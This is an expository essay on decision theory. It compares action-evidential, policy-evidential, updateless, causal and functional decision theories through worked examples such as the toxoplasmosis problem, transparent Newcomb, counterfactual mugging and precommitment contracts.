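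The policy-evidential agent is right about this. A fair coin decided what is in the box, so people who look and then buy get the check half the time and lose $2,000 on average. The action-evidential agent leaves out its own later choice and so loses $1,000 more than if it had paid the fee. But it could also avoid this loss by learning what it will do; Wells's own agent knows what it will do and pays the fee.

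Wells uses the example against evidential decision theory in general, because causal agents look at the light, take the box for free and gain $1,000 on average. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* argues that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which evidential agents do worse, and that they do at least as well as causal agents in each of four problems the example could stand for.

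It is less clear how an agent would come to know its later choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of artificial agents that predict their own acts together with their observations, learn from both, and choose by action-evidential value. The paper sets the policy-evidential view aside as hard to formalize in its setting. When such an agent works out its best policy, it ignores its predictions about its own acts. Those predictions still converge on what it actually does if its prior gave enough weight to the world it lives in, itself included.

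This would help an agent that often looks inside the box. But the convergence is along the agent's actual history. If the agent always leaves the box shut, it never finds out what would happen if it looked, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will predict this correctly.

So an agent with a good model of itself can get the benefits of the policy-evidential view in these cases without adopting it. The policy-evidential formula also has a problem, which is easier to see in an example without a predictor.

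### The kitten and the doctor

The earlier example of the kitten and the parasite is called the toxoplasmosis problem. In the one-shot version, the agent has a 50% chance of having the parasite, which costs it 10 units of utility. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and 80% of infected people pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people. (Philosophers usually call this the smoking lesion problem. Everitt and colleagues avoid the name because everybody now knows that smoking does cause cancer.)

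| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Don't pet it | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

So the evidential agent leaves the kitten alone and the causal agent pets it.

In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and ensures that it won't fall ill. If it skips the doctor, what happens next depends on whether it is infected. An infected agent has an 80% chance of falling ill at once and a 20% chance of meeting a kitten first, while a healthy agent always meets a kitten. The rates of petting are the same as before. An infected agent that skips the doctor eventually loses 10, whatever it does with the kitten.

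Start with the kitten. If the agent meets one and leaves it alone, the probability that it is infected is

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/21,

so this is worth −10/21. Petting would be worth −31/9, so on either evidential view the agent leaves the kitten alone.

Now go back to the first step. The action-evidential agent thinks it has a 40% chance of falling ill at once if it skips the doctor, and a 60% chance of meeting a kitten. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

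0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.29.

This is worse than losing 4, so it goes to the doctor. A causal agent would go too. It would pet any kitten it met, and skipping the doctor is worth −4.4 to it.

The policy-evidential agent also conditions on its plan to leave any kitten alone. By Everitt and colleagues' calculation, this lowers its chance of falling ill at once to 10/31, and skipping the doctor is worth

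(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.55.

So it doesn't go. The two agents would make different choices for any fee between 3.55 and 4.29.

(The appendix to the paper has two slips here. It gives the chance of falling ill as 20/31 in one place, although the next page uses 10/31 and Leike and Everitt's code agrees with 10/31. It also explains the result by the fact that the agent "would pet the cat", where it should be "would not pet the cat".)

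The number doesn't come from the explanation in the main text, though that explanation sounds reasonable. According to it, the agent learns that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one. Infected people usually would, so the agent is probably healthy and doesn't need a doctor. One would expect an agent that treats its plans as evidence to reason this way. A defender of the tickle defence would dispute the inference, because on that view the agent already knows how strongly it wants to pet cats and learns nothing more from its choice.

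### The act that does nothing

Everybody in the model acts twice, including people who fall ill before they meet a kitten. These people have nothing left to decide, so Leike and Everitt give them an empty act in which they choose "yes" or "no", each with probability 1/2, and the choice has no effect. The policy must still cover this case, and it prescribes "no".

This choice doesn't affect anybody's health or utility. But the policy-evidential agent conditions on it, because a history in which the agent falls ill and chooses "yes" doesn't fit the policy. Conditioning on the policy therefore removes half of the futures in which the agent falls ill immediately.

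Let q be the probability of choosing "no" after falling ill. The weight for falling ill at once and choosing "no" is 0.4q. The weight for leaving a kitten alone is 0.02 with the parasite and 0.4 without it. Skipping the doctor is then worth

−10 × (0.4q + 0.02) / (0.4q + 0.42)

| Probability of "no" after falling ill | Policy-evidential value of skipping the doctor | See the doctor for a fee of 4? |
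|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2.31 | No |
| 0.5 | −3.55 | No |
| 0.62 | −4.01 | Yes |
| 1 | −5.12 | Yes |

The verdict changes at a probability of about 0.617. If we assume that people who fall ill nearly always choose "no", the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor, even with the parasite, the kitten and the fee unchanged. The action-evidential value stays at −4.29 whatever the probability, because the action-evidential agent doesn't condition on the empty act when it decides about the doctor.

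At the bottom of the table, where the empty act gives no information, the plan to leave kittens alone raises the probability that the agent is infected from 50% to 51%, the opposite of what the explanation in the text implies. The published figure is reassuring only because of the empty act.

### Fitting a policy and having one

To see what has gone wrong, imagine 100 people who skip the doctor, 50 of whom are infected. Of the infected, 40 fall ill at once. The other 10 meet a kitten, and 2 of them leave it alone. The 50 healthy people all meet a kitten, and 40 of them leave it alone.

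If we count everyone among the 100 whose history fits the policy of not petting kittens, we include all 40 people who fell ill immediately, because they never met a kitten. But if infected people in general have an 80% chance of being the petting sort, then 32 of those 40 would have petted a kitten if they had met one. Those 32 don't have the policy, even though their histories fit it.

| People counted | Number | Infected | Average utility |
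|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't pet a kitten | 82 | 42 | −5.12 |
| Didn't pet a kitten, and chose "no" if they fell ill at once | 62 | 22 | −3.55 |
| Would not pet a kitten if they met one | 50 | 10 | −2 |

Only the last row matches the idea of learning what kind of agent one is. It includes the 8 people who fell ill at once but would have left a kitten alone, and the 2 infected and 40 healthy people who did leave one alone. Only 20% of them are infected, so skipping the doctor is worth −2.

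Everitt and colleagues may be right that an agent that treats its disposition as evidence would refuse the doctor, and on this way of counting it refuses by a wider margin than they report. But their definition conditions on a different fact, and it implies refusal only because of the probability they happened to choose for the empty act. With a probability of 0.2, the formula would have given exactly −2. The empty act would then have worked like the question "would you have left a kitten alone?", to which 20% of the people who fell ill could truthfully answer yes.

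The model gives the probability that an infected person pets a kitten after meeting one, but doesn't specify it for people who fell ill first. I assumed the same rate for them in the last row.

 

Two models could assign the same probability to every act and observation and still differ on what those people would have done. The policy-evidential value, like the action-evidential value, depends only on these probabilities. That was an advantage of the action-evidential value in the previous section, but it is a drawback here, because a disposition that nobody acts on doesn't affect the probabilities.

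The difference also explains an odd value in the looking problem. An agent that takes one box only if it is empty has a policy-evidential value of $500,500. Whatever this agent sees, its act doesn't match the box, which happens in only 1% of cases. The policy-evidential value is the average payoff over those cases, half of which have a full box. It measures how well people do when they happen to act as a contrarian would. A real contrarian would find the box empty if the predictor forecast the agent's response to a full box.

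### Can the agent make rain less likely?

Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that a policy-evidential agent could give itself good news about the weather. Suppose the agent plans to take a very unlikely action if it rains. Few rainy histories fit this plan, so conditioning on it makes rain less likely.

They answer that it couldn't, because most such plans aren't time-consistent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and the agent's model assigns a 90% chance to the agent taking an umbrella if it rains. If it is dry, the agent has nothing to decide. Conditional on the plan to leave the umbrella at home in the rain, the probability of rain is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. But if it rains, the agent will want the umbrella, so it can't adopt this plan.

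The test of time consistency rules out plans that the agent would regret, but it doesn't help if the unlikely act is as good as the likely one, as with the empty act after falling ill. Suppose people who fall ill choose "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Skipping the doctor is worth −4.87 with a plan to choose "yes" and −1.30 with a plan to choose "no". Both plans pass the test, since neither choice has any effect and the agent would be willing to carry out either. If the agent settles ties by picking the plan with the higher value, it will plan to choose "no" and become confident that it won't fall ill.

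Conditioning on a sensible plan changes the probability of rain too. Given the plan to take the umbrella if it rains, that probability is 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. It would be 37.5% if the agent had given itself only a 60% chance of taking the umbrella in the rain. The agent will carry out this plan and didn't choose it to get good news. Rain becomes less likely only because the agent was unsure what it would do in the rain and had nothing to be unsure about on a dry day.

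None of this happens if the agent conditions on its disposition. A person disposed to take an umbrella in the rain has that disposition on dry days too. If the disposition is independent of the weather, learning about it leaves the probability of rain at 50%, and the agent doesn't need time consistency to rule out the strange plans.

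## Choosing a policy as if nothing had yet been observed

On the updateless view, an agent judges each complete rule for acting, including its instructions for situations that never come up, by how good it would be to learn that it has that rule. It makes this judgment with the beliefs it held before it observed anything. It then does what the best rule prescribes in its actual situation.

Let x be a complete course of events and u(x) its total utility. The updateless evidential value of a policy π is

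V(π) = Σₓ P(x | the agent has π) u(x)

Unlike the policy-evidential formula, this formula doesn't condition on the history so far, so the value of a policy stays the same however much the agent learns. It conditions on the agent having the policy, whereas the policy-evidential formula only requires the agent's acts to fit the policy.

### Plans, strategies and programs

The idea has roots in an older debate about threats and promises. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Taking revenge now would only add to her loss. But Bob rarely steals from people who take revenge, so she may still be better off being one of them. Suppose Alice loses 5 from a theft and another 20 from taking revenge, and Bob steals from vengeful people 2% of the time and always steals from everyone else. She then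 loses 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 on average if she is vengeful, compared with 5 if she is forgiving.

David Gauthier defended a rule for such cases in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). According to Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the rule applies to agents that have planned or committed themselves ahead of time. Meacham's own rule needs no earlier plan. It ranks "comprehensive strategies", each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A strategy S has the "cohesive expected utility"

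CoEU(S) = Σₓ ic(x|S) iu(x),

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities. (This is the evidential version. Meacham allows a causal one too.) The agent performs whatever act the best strategy picks out for its present situation. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do at the start, even if the thought never occurred to it then.

Wei Dai arrived at a similar rule by thinking about computer programs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. The world is a program that runs the algorithm inside it, and the algorithm may be unsure which program that is. For each possible output, it works out how all these programs would run if it returned that output on input X, and then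 it returns the output with the best results. It never uses what it has seen to set a program's probability to zero.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this out as a formula. Let E be a list of how each program runs, and let M be the algorithm's "mathematical intuition", a function that supplies the probabilities. Summing over all E, the value of returning Y on input X is

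EU(Y) = Σ M(X,Y,E) U(E)

Dai later found a fault in this version, which picks one output at a time. LessWrong illustrates it with a coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it would have chosen $10 had the coin landed the other way, and doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about that. Then choosing $10 has an expected value of $9 and choosing $20 has an expected value of $2, so it chooses $10. It reasons the same way when the coin lands on the other side.

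The revised theory, UDT1.1, evaluates whole mappings from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) U(E)

The coin example has four mappings. "Always $20" is worth $20, "always $10" is worth $10, and the two mixed ones are worth nothing. The agent picks the first and gets $20 however the coin lands. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) compares the earlier version to a game in which the players are the same agent in different situations. The players all want the same thing, but if each chooses separately, they can settle on a combination that none of them can improve by changing only its own move, even though a better one exists.

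Dai left open how the algorithm should assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and this remains the least finished part of the theory. The examples below only require ranking policies by the formula at the start of this section.

### What the agent still learns

The name "updateless" is slightly misleading, because an updateless agent does respond to what it sees. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The agent's best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so it starts with 1/2 and, if the first ball is red, states 4/9 next. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would give the same answers.

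To see why, split the value of a policy according to what the agent observes:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o|π) × (expected utility after observing o, given π)

In the urn example, the agent's policy doesn't affect the chance of drawing red first, and the agent's score after drawing red doesn't depend on what it would have said after drawing white. The agent can therefore choose the instruction for each observation separately, and the best one is to do what an updateful agent would do after that observation.

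The updateless view leads to different choices when one of these conditions fails. The policy may affect how likely the agent is to make a certain observation, as in Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, or the payoff after one observation may depend on what the agent would have done after another.

### A million dollars in plain view

The agent sees into both boxes before it chooses. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise left it empty. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) analyse this version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

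An agent that takes both boxes whatever it sees nearly always finds the second box empty. Its expected winnings are

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

An agent that takes one box if it is full, and both if it is empty, can expect

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010.

(MacDermott and colleagues' footnote leaves $1,000 out of the first sum, but their total of $11,000 is right.)

The table gives the value of all four policies before the agent looks and after it has looked.

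| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Value before looking | Value after seeing it full | Value after seeing it empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

An updateless agent chooses by the third column. It adopts the policy in the top row, so if it then sees a million dollars, it leaves the other $1,000. One-boxing on a full box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

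An updateful evidential agent takes both boxes. In the original problem, its act is evidence about its rule, its rule is evidence about the forecast, and the forecast determines whether the box contains the million. Once the agent has seen the contents, its act is no longer evidence about them. If the box is full, the agent assigns that fact probability 1 whether it takes one box or both, so it takes both for the extra $1,000. It can then conclude that the predictor probably made one of its rare mistakes, but it still has the money.

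MacDermott and colleagues point out that to do as well as the updateless agent, the updateful agent must both evaluate policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what it has seen. Suppose it ranks the four policies after seeing that the box is full, using everything it now knows. It then goes by the fourth column, where both policies that take two boxes are worth $1,001,000. They find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy while conditioning on the observation gives a different answer from choosing an act.

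Their models contain only one decision, and the claim needs more care when there are several. In the looking problem, the policy-evidential agent's plan changed the value of looking, but only while the box was still shut. After looking, the agent took both boxes, like every other agent that updates.

The top policy in the table also appeared in the looking problem, as "look, take one box only if it is full", where its policy-evidential value was only $500,500. The model there tied the box's contents to the act the agent actually takes. If the predictor instead forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box, the same policy is worth $990,010.

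Suppose the agent can again choose whether to look. The predictor forecasts what agents who don't look will choose, and how agents who look will respond to a full box, with a 1% error rate in both cases. Taking one box without looking has an expected value of $990,000. Looking, then taking one box if it is full, has an expected value of $990,010, because an agent who finds that the predictor has wrongly left the box empty can take the $1,000 as well. An updateless agent would therefore pay up to $10 to look, whereas the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut, and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000.

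### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues use the distinction between updateful and updateless theories to build a taxonomy. An updateful theory evaluates the agent's act, D, conditional on what the agent has observed, Obs, while an updateless theory evaluates the agent's decision rule, R, without conditioning on Obs.

| | Evidential | Causal or functional |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | E[U \| D, Obs] | E[U \| do(D), Obs] |
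| Updateless | E[U \| R] | E[U \| do(R)] |

Causal and functional theories share a formula but use different models of what depends on what. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. An intervention in a functional model therefore changes what all the copies do, rather than only what this particular agent does, as in an ordinary causal model.

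The difference matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two agents with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
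| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, all three updateful theories recommend taking both and all three updateless theories recommend taking one, so the dispute about evidence and causation makes no difference. Even a causal agent takes one box if it evaluates interventions on its policy, as in Barnett's policy-based causal theory, because the predictor's forecast depends on that policy. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, whether a theory is updateless doesn't matter, because neither twin observes anything before choosing. The updateless causal agent still defects, because changing its own policy doesn't physically change its twin's.

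Functional decision theory in its usual form is updateless. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for it, and easier to apply. A functional agent has to know what would happen if its source code produced a different output everywhere, and nobody yet knows how to find that out, even in principle. An updateless evidential agent needs only ordinary statistics about agents with different rules.

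That may be harder than it sounds, because people's acts don't reveal their whole rule. For example, if someone fell ill before they met a kitten, their acts don't show what they would have done if they had met one while healthy.

The two theories also disagree about that kind of problem. Leaving kittens alone doesn't make anybody healthier, so a functional agent pets them. An updateless evidential agent treats a disposition to leave them alone as evidence that it is healthy. By the last section's calculation, it values skipping the doctor at −2, so it refuses to pay 4 for a visit. Becoming updateless doesn't fix this. MacDermott and colleagues give this disagreement little weight, since philosophers question whether such problems are well defined.

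### What the predictor must respond to

Transparent boxes can make a problem inconsistent. The contrarian from the first section never acts in a way that matches the contents of the box, so any forecast of its act is wrong.

Treating the predictor's accuracy as a bare statistic, with no causal story attached, does not avoid the trouble. Suppose that 99% of people who take one box had a full box, and 99% of people who take both had an empty one. Contrarians take one box only when it is empty, so in a population of contrarians the first figure would be 0% whatever the predictor does. The difficulty arises because the contents and the act are each made to depend on the other.

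MacDermott and colleagues' remedy is to make the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule. The probabilities then fit together in order:

P(rule) × P(contents | rule) × P(act | rule, contents)

The first two factors can take any values, and the policy determines the third, so even a contrarian causes no contradiction. A predictor that forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box is a special case of one that responds to the agent's policy.

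Meacham instead solves the problem by excluding contrarians. This works, but it leaves the agent with fewer policies to compare, and someone has to decide which ones to exclude. If the predictor responds to the agent's policy, the agent can compare all four.

### Cases where updating costs money

The updateless view has attractions besides the million dollars. Some of the most awkward recommendations of evidential decision theory arise only because the agent updates first, and the updateless view avoids them.

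One example, with numbers from *UDT1.01*, is a blackmail letter. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond to the letter by paying $100. The letter explains all this. An updateful evidential agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, the house has no termites, and if it refuses, the house has them. It would rather lose $100 than $10,000, so it pays.

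Of 100 owners who would pay, 99 have no termites, get the letter and lose $100 each. The other has termites and gets no letter. The average loss across all 100 is $199. Of 100 owners who would refuse, only the one with termites gets a letter, and the average loss is $100. A policy of paying brings more letters without preventing any termites, so an updateless evidential agent refuses.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised another example, which Meacham describes. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win.

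The evidential agent updates on each forecast and bets on the Red Sox whichever one it hears. If it hears that it will win, it would rather win $2 than $1, and if it hears that it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. But the Red Sox lose nine times out of ten, so it can expect to lose $7 over ten bets. Judged before any forecast, always betting on the Yankees is worth 10 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = $7, so the updateless agent bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor says.

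John, the kidnapped man who pays to make his red light less alarming, is in a similar position. An updateless evidential agent in his place would keep its dollar. In all three cases, the policy changes how often the agent receives a particular piece of news, and an agent that updates on the news before choosing ignores this effect.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the cases so far, agents with the updateless policy usually end up better off than the others. That policy is harder to accept in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). A completely honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains these rules and asks for the money.

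Before the toss, with a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. An updateful evidential agent refuses, though it would have agreed to pay if someone had asked it beforehand. An updateless agent pays.

If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the policy of paying is worth $4,900 and the policy of not paying is worth $50. Paying remains better as long as the accuracy is above 50.5%.

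In transparent Newcomb, an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind has usually just become a millionaire, and it would probably not have seen the million if it had a different policy. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy doesn't affect how the coin lands. The person who pays $100 gets nothing for it, and the person who would have benefited doesn't exist. It is hard to argue for paying by asking those who refuse why they aren't rich, because among people whose coin landed tails, those who refused are $100 richer.

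According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has suggested making paying more intuitive by imagining that the predictor makes such offers regularly. If a new coin is tossed each time, someone who always pays can expect to be $495,000 ahead after 100 offers. Most people would pay in that case, but so would an updateful agent if it expected its present choice to be evidence about its later ones. The repeated version therefore doesn't show that one should pay when there is only one coin and it has already landed.

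An updateful agent might also pay for another reason. If the predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent, then the agent being asked for $100 might be the simulation, in a world where the coin landed heads. If the agent gives this a probability of one half and cares about the original's money, paying again has an expected value of $4,950. LessWrong's analysis sets this possibility aside. This argument resembles Neal's argument about nearly perfect prediction in Newcomb's problem, and neither applies if the predictor uses a method other than simulation.

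### Why go by beliefs one no longer has?

Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 in a box they can see into. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that the rational choice with transparent boxes is to take both, since this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Schwarz accepts that most people who take one box leave with a million and most who take both leave with $1,000, but denies that this shows taking one box is rational.

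An updateless theorist can answer that agents who would take the extra $1,000 seldom see the million. That is true, but this agent does see it. The two sides may be answering different questions, one about which policy to have and the other about which act to perform.

Meacham finds it hard to state, without begging the question, the complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current beliefs, not its initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, anyone making the complaint assumes that the standard theory is right. If it means following the cohesive rule, an agent that follows the rule is already being reasonable. Meacham prefers to judge the theories by whether their recommendations are intuitively correct. Transparent Newcomb counts against the updateless view by that test, and Meacham lists taking one box there among the rule's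 counterintuitive results.

Barnett gives a more direct defense of refusing to condition on observations. Barnett argues that an agent can't take proper account of predictors without this refusal, and that it is a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances. Someone who has promised to pay a debt is more trustworthy if they don't reconsider whether to pay when the bill arrives.

Meacham's other counterintuitive result involves no predictor. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so the cohesive rule recommends going. But the rule ranks policies on the assumption that the agent will follow them, and she probably won't. Everitt and colleagues' requirement of time consistency was meant to exclude plans like this one. The problem doesn't arise for an agent that reliably follows the updateless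 rule, but the rule is a bad guide for an agent that follows it only some of the time.

### Which prior?

The updateless view depends on beliefs held "before any observation", and nobody has settled what those are. Meacham considers three candidates. The first is the beliefs the agent actually started life with, but it seems arbitrary to give them so much authority. The second, which Meacham prefers, is the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one rational set of such beliefs or whether different agents may have different ones. The third is the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's position.

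The choice can reverse the theory's advice. If an agent has been certain from the start that the box is full, its prior values are those in the fourth column of the table above, and it takes both boxes. Meacham considers an agent that has been certain from the start that the box is empty, which also takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. He doesn't think this agent has made the usual mistake, because it never expected one-boxing to make it rich. But if it also knows how reliable the predictor is, its initial certainty conflicts with the chances it accepts, and its poor result is unsurprising.

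At the other extreme, the agent might choose its policy using the probabilities it had before it heard of the predictor. Suppose it then gave probability p to meeting the counterfactual mugger, and probability q to meeting a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anybody who would refuse the mugger. The policy of paying is worth $4,950p and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000q. If the agent initially thought the second predictor even half as likely as the first, it should refuse, although it has now met the mugger and has never seen any sign of the second predictor.

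Defenders of the updateless view can reply that a sensible prior gives strange predictors very little probability, and that predictors who reward paying may roughly cancel out those who reward refusing. That may be so, but both claims have to be true of the prior itself, because an updateless agent can't use later evidence to dismiss a possibility in which a predictor rewards it for ignoring that evidence.

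The standard examples hide the difficulty of choosing a prior by supplying one in the description: the coin is fair, and the predictor is honest and 99% accurate. *UDT1.01* makes a similar criticism of the formal theory, which starts with a huge amount of information about the world and no account of where it came from. The number of policies is also a problem. With two acts and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. There is no general shortcut for searching them, because for any policy one can invent a world that rewards that policy and punishes all others.

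### Learning that the prior was wrong

An updateful agent with a poor prior can often recover, because enough evidence will outweigh most initial mistakes. The urn example shows that an updateless agent can learn too, as long as its payoff in one possible world doesn't depend on what it would do in another. If its payoff does depend on that, the agent may keep acting on a mistake forever.

Suppose the counterfactual mugger comes back every week and always refers to the same coin toss. On heads, the agent would have received $10,000 a week, and on tails it must pay $100 a week. Over n weeks, the policy of always paying has an expected value of $4,950n under the agent's original beliefs. An updateless agent therefore keeps paying, even after knowing for years how the coin landed.

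This looks worse if the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. An agent that had no idea at the start may have given each answer a probability of 50%. If it is also updateless about mathematics, it still pays after it has calculated the digit and knows that the other case was never possible.

Some people don't find this worrying, because if it was right to pay once, it seems right to accept a larger version of the same bargain. But the bargain is good only if the agent's prior deserved to be trusted, and an agent that started out knowing almost nothing has little reason to think its prior did.

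A compromise called open-minded updatelessness lets the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when it changes its mind about how one should choose a prior. The agent remains updateless about ordinary observations, such as the result of a coin flip. The motivation is that people aren't sure which prior they endorse, and it would be odd to stay committed to a first guess.

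Under a different proposal, the agent updates on everything, but with a delay. At each moment it chooses its policy using the beliefs it held at an earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward as the agent gets older. This agent pays the weekly mugger for a while and then stops.

Or the agent could treat heads and tails as two parties to a bargain. Suppose it has $500 and the mugger will come five times. If it pays k times, it ends with 500 + 10,000k dollars on heads and 500 − 100k on tails. One standard bargaining rule maximises the product of the two sums:

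| Times the agent pays | Money on heads | Money on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. An agent that maximised expected dollars would pay all five times and end up with nothing on tails.

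All these proposals give up some of what made the updateless view attractive. If a predictor knows that the agent will stop paying after two weeks, it will pay out on heads for only two weeks. The agent also can't tell in advance which updates are safe, since for any update, a predictor could reward the agent for not making it. And an agent that now expects to lose by updating next month has a reason to commit this month to not updating.

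## When refusing a contract is the better choice

An agent that expects to abandon a good plan can try to commit to it in advance. Commitment may cost money, so the agent needs to know what it is worth. In a problem that Everitt and colleagues call Newcomb with Precommitment, the agent may pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It then makes the usual choice between the opaque box and both boxes.

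In this model, the predictor forecasts that everyone who signs will take one box, so every signer gets a full box. Taking it alone pays $1,000,000, while taking both pays $1,001,000 minus the $2,000 fine, or $999,000. Signers therefore take one box whichever decision theory they follow, and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above $1,000 would have the same effect.

Leike and Everitt's code gives these values, with the price of the contract already subtracted:

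| Policy | Both evidential values | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both boxes | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The theories agree about signing because an agent that signs has no uncertainty left about the box. The action-evidential and policy-evidential values are the same in every row because the agent learns nothing about the box between the two steps. The agent receives its winnings only at the second step, and by then both kinds of agent have counted the choice of boxes as evidence.

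Both evidential agents therefore refuse the contract and take one box. The causal agent can't plan to do the same, because without the contract it would take both boxes when the time came. Signing is worth $700,000 to it and refusing is worth $501,000, so it signs.

### The highest price worth paying

If the contract costs c dollars, signing is worth 1,000,000 − c. An evidential agent signs if this is more than 990,000, so it pays at most $10,000. A causal agent signs if it is more than 501,000, so it pays at most $499,000.

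Everitt and colleagues explain the evidential agent's refusal by pointing out that it will take one box anyway and doesn't need the contract. If that were the whole explanation, the agent wouldn't pay even a dollar to sign. It will pay up to $10,000, because signing also makes the forecast certain and so removes the 1% chance that the box it takes is empty. If the predictor were still only 99% accurate about signers, signing would be worth 990,000 − c, and an evidential agent would pay nothing.

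This insurance is worth more when the predictor is less accurate. At an error rate of 40%, taking one box without a contract has an expected value of $600,000, so an evidential agent would pay up to $400,000 for certainty. It would sign the $300,000 contract at any error rate between 30% and 49.95%. Above 49.95%, it would no longer take one box without a contract.

The causal agent's limit of $499,000 depends on its belief that, if it refuses, the box is as likely to be full as empty. But if the prediction is still to come, a causal agent that knows it will take both boxes should expect the predictor to foresee this. Refusing then gives it only a 1% chance of a full box and is worth $11,000.

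| Forecast for signers | Evidential agent's limit | Causal agent's limit, if refusing leaves a 50% chance of a full box | Causal agent's limit, if refusing leaves a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be one-boxing | $10,000 | $499,000 | $989,000 |
| 99% accurate | $0 | $489,000 | $979,000 |

### Signing after the prediction

Suppose instead that the offer comes after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. The causal agent no longer wants the contract, because signing can't affect the contents and would make the agent give up the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes. It would sign only if paid more than $1,000. According to LessWrong's *pre commitment*, two-boxers typically hold that committing yourself wins the million only if you do it before the prediction.

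For an evidential agent, the timing matters less than whether the predictor anticipated the contract. If the predictor took the contract into account and is still right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 whether or not the agent signs, so the agent would sign for free but wouldn't pay to sign.

If the predictor doesn't know about the contract, an evidential agent has a strong reason not to sign. The fine makes everyone who signs take one box, including people the predictor expected to take both, so taking one box after signing is no evidence about the forecast. If signing isn't evidence either, the chance of a full box is 50%, and signing is worth only $500,000.

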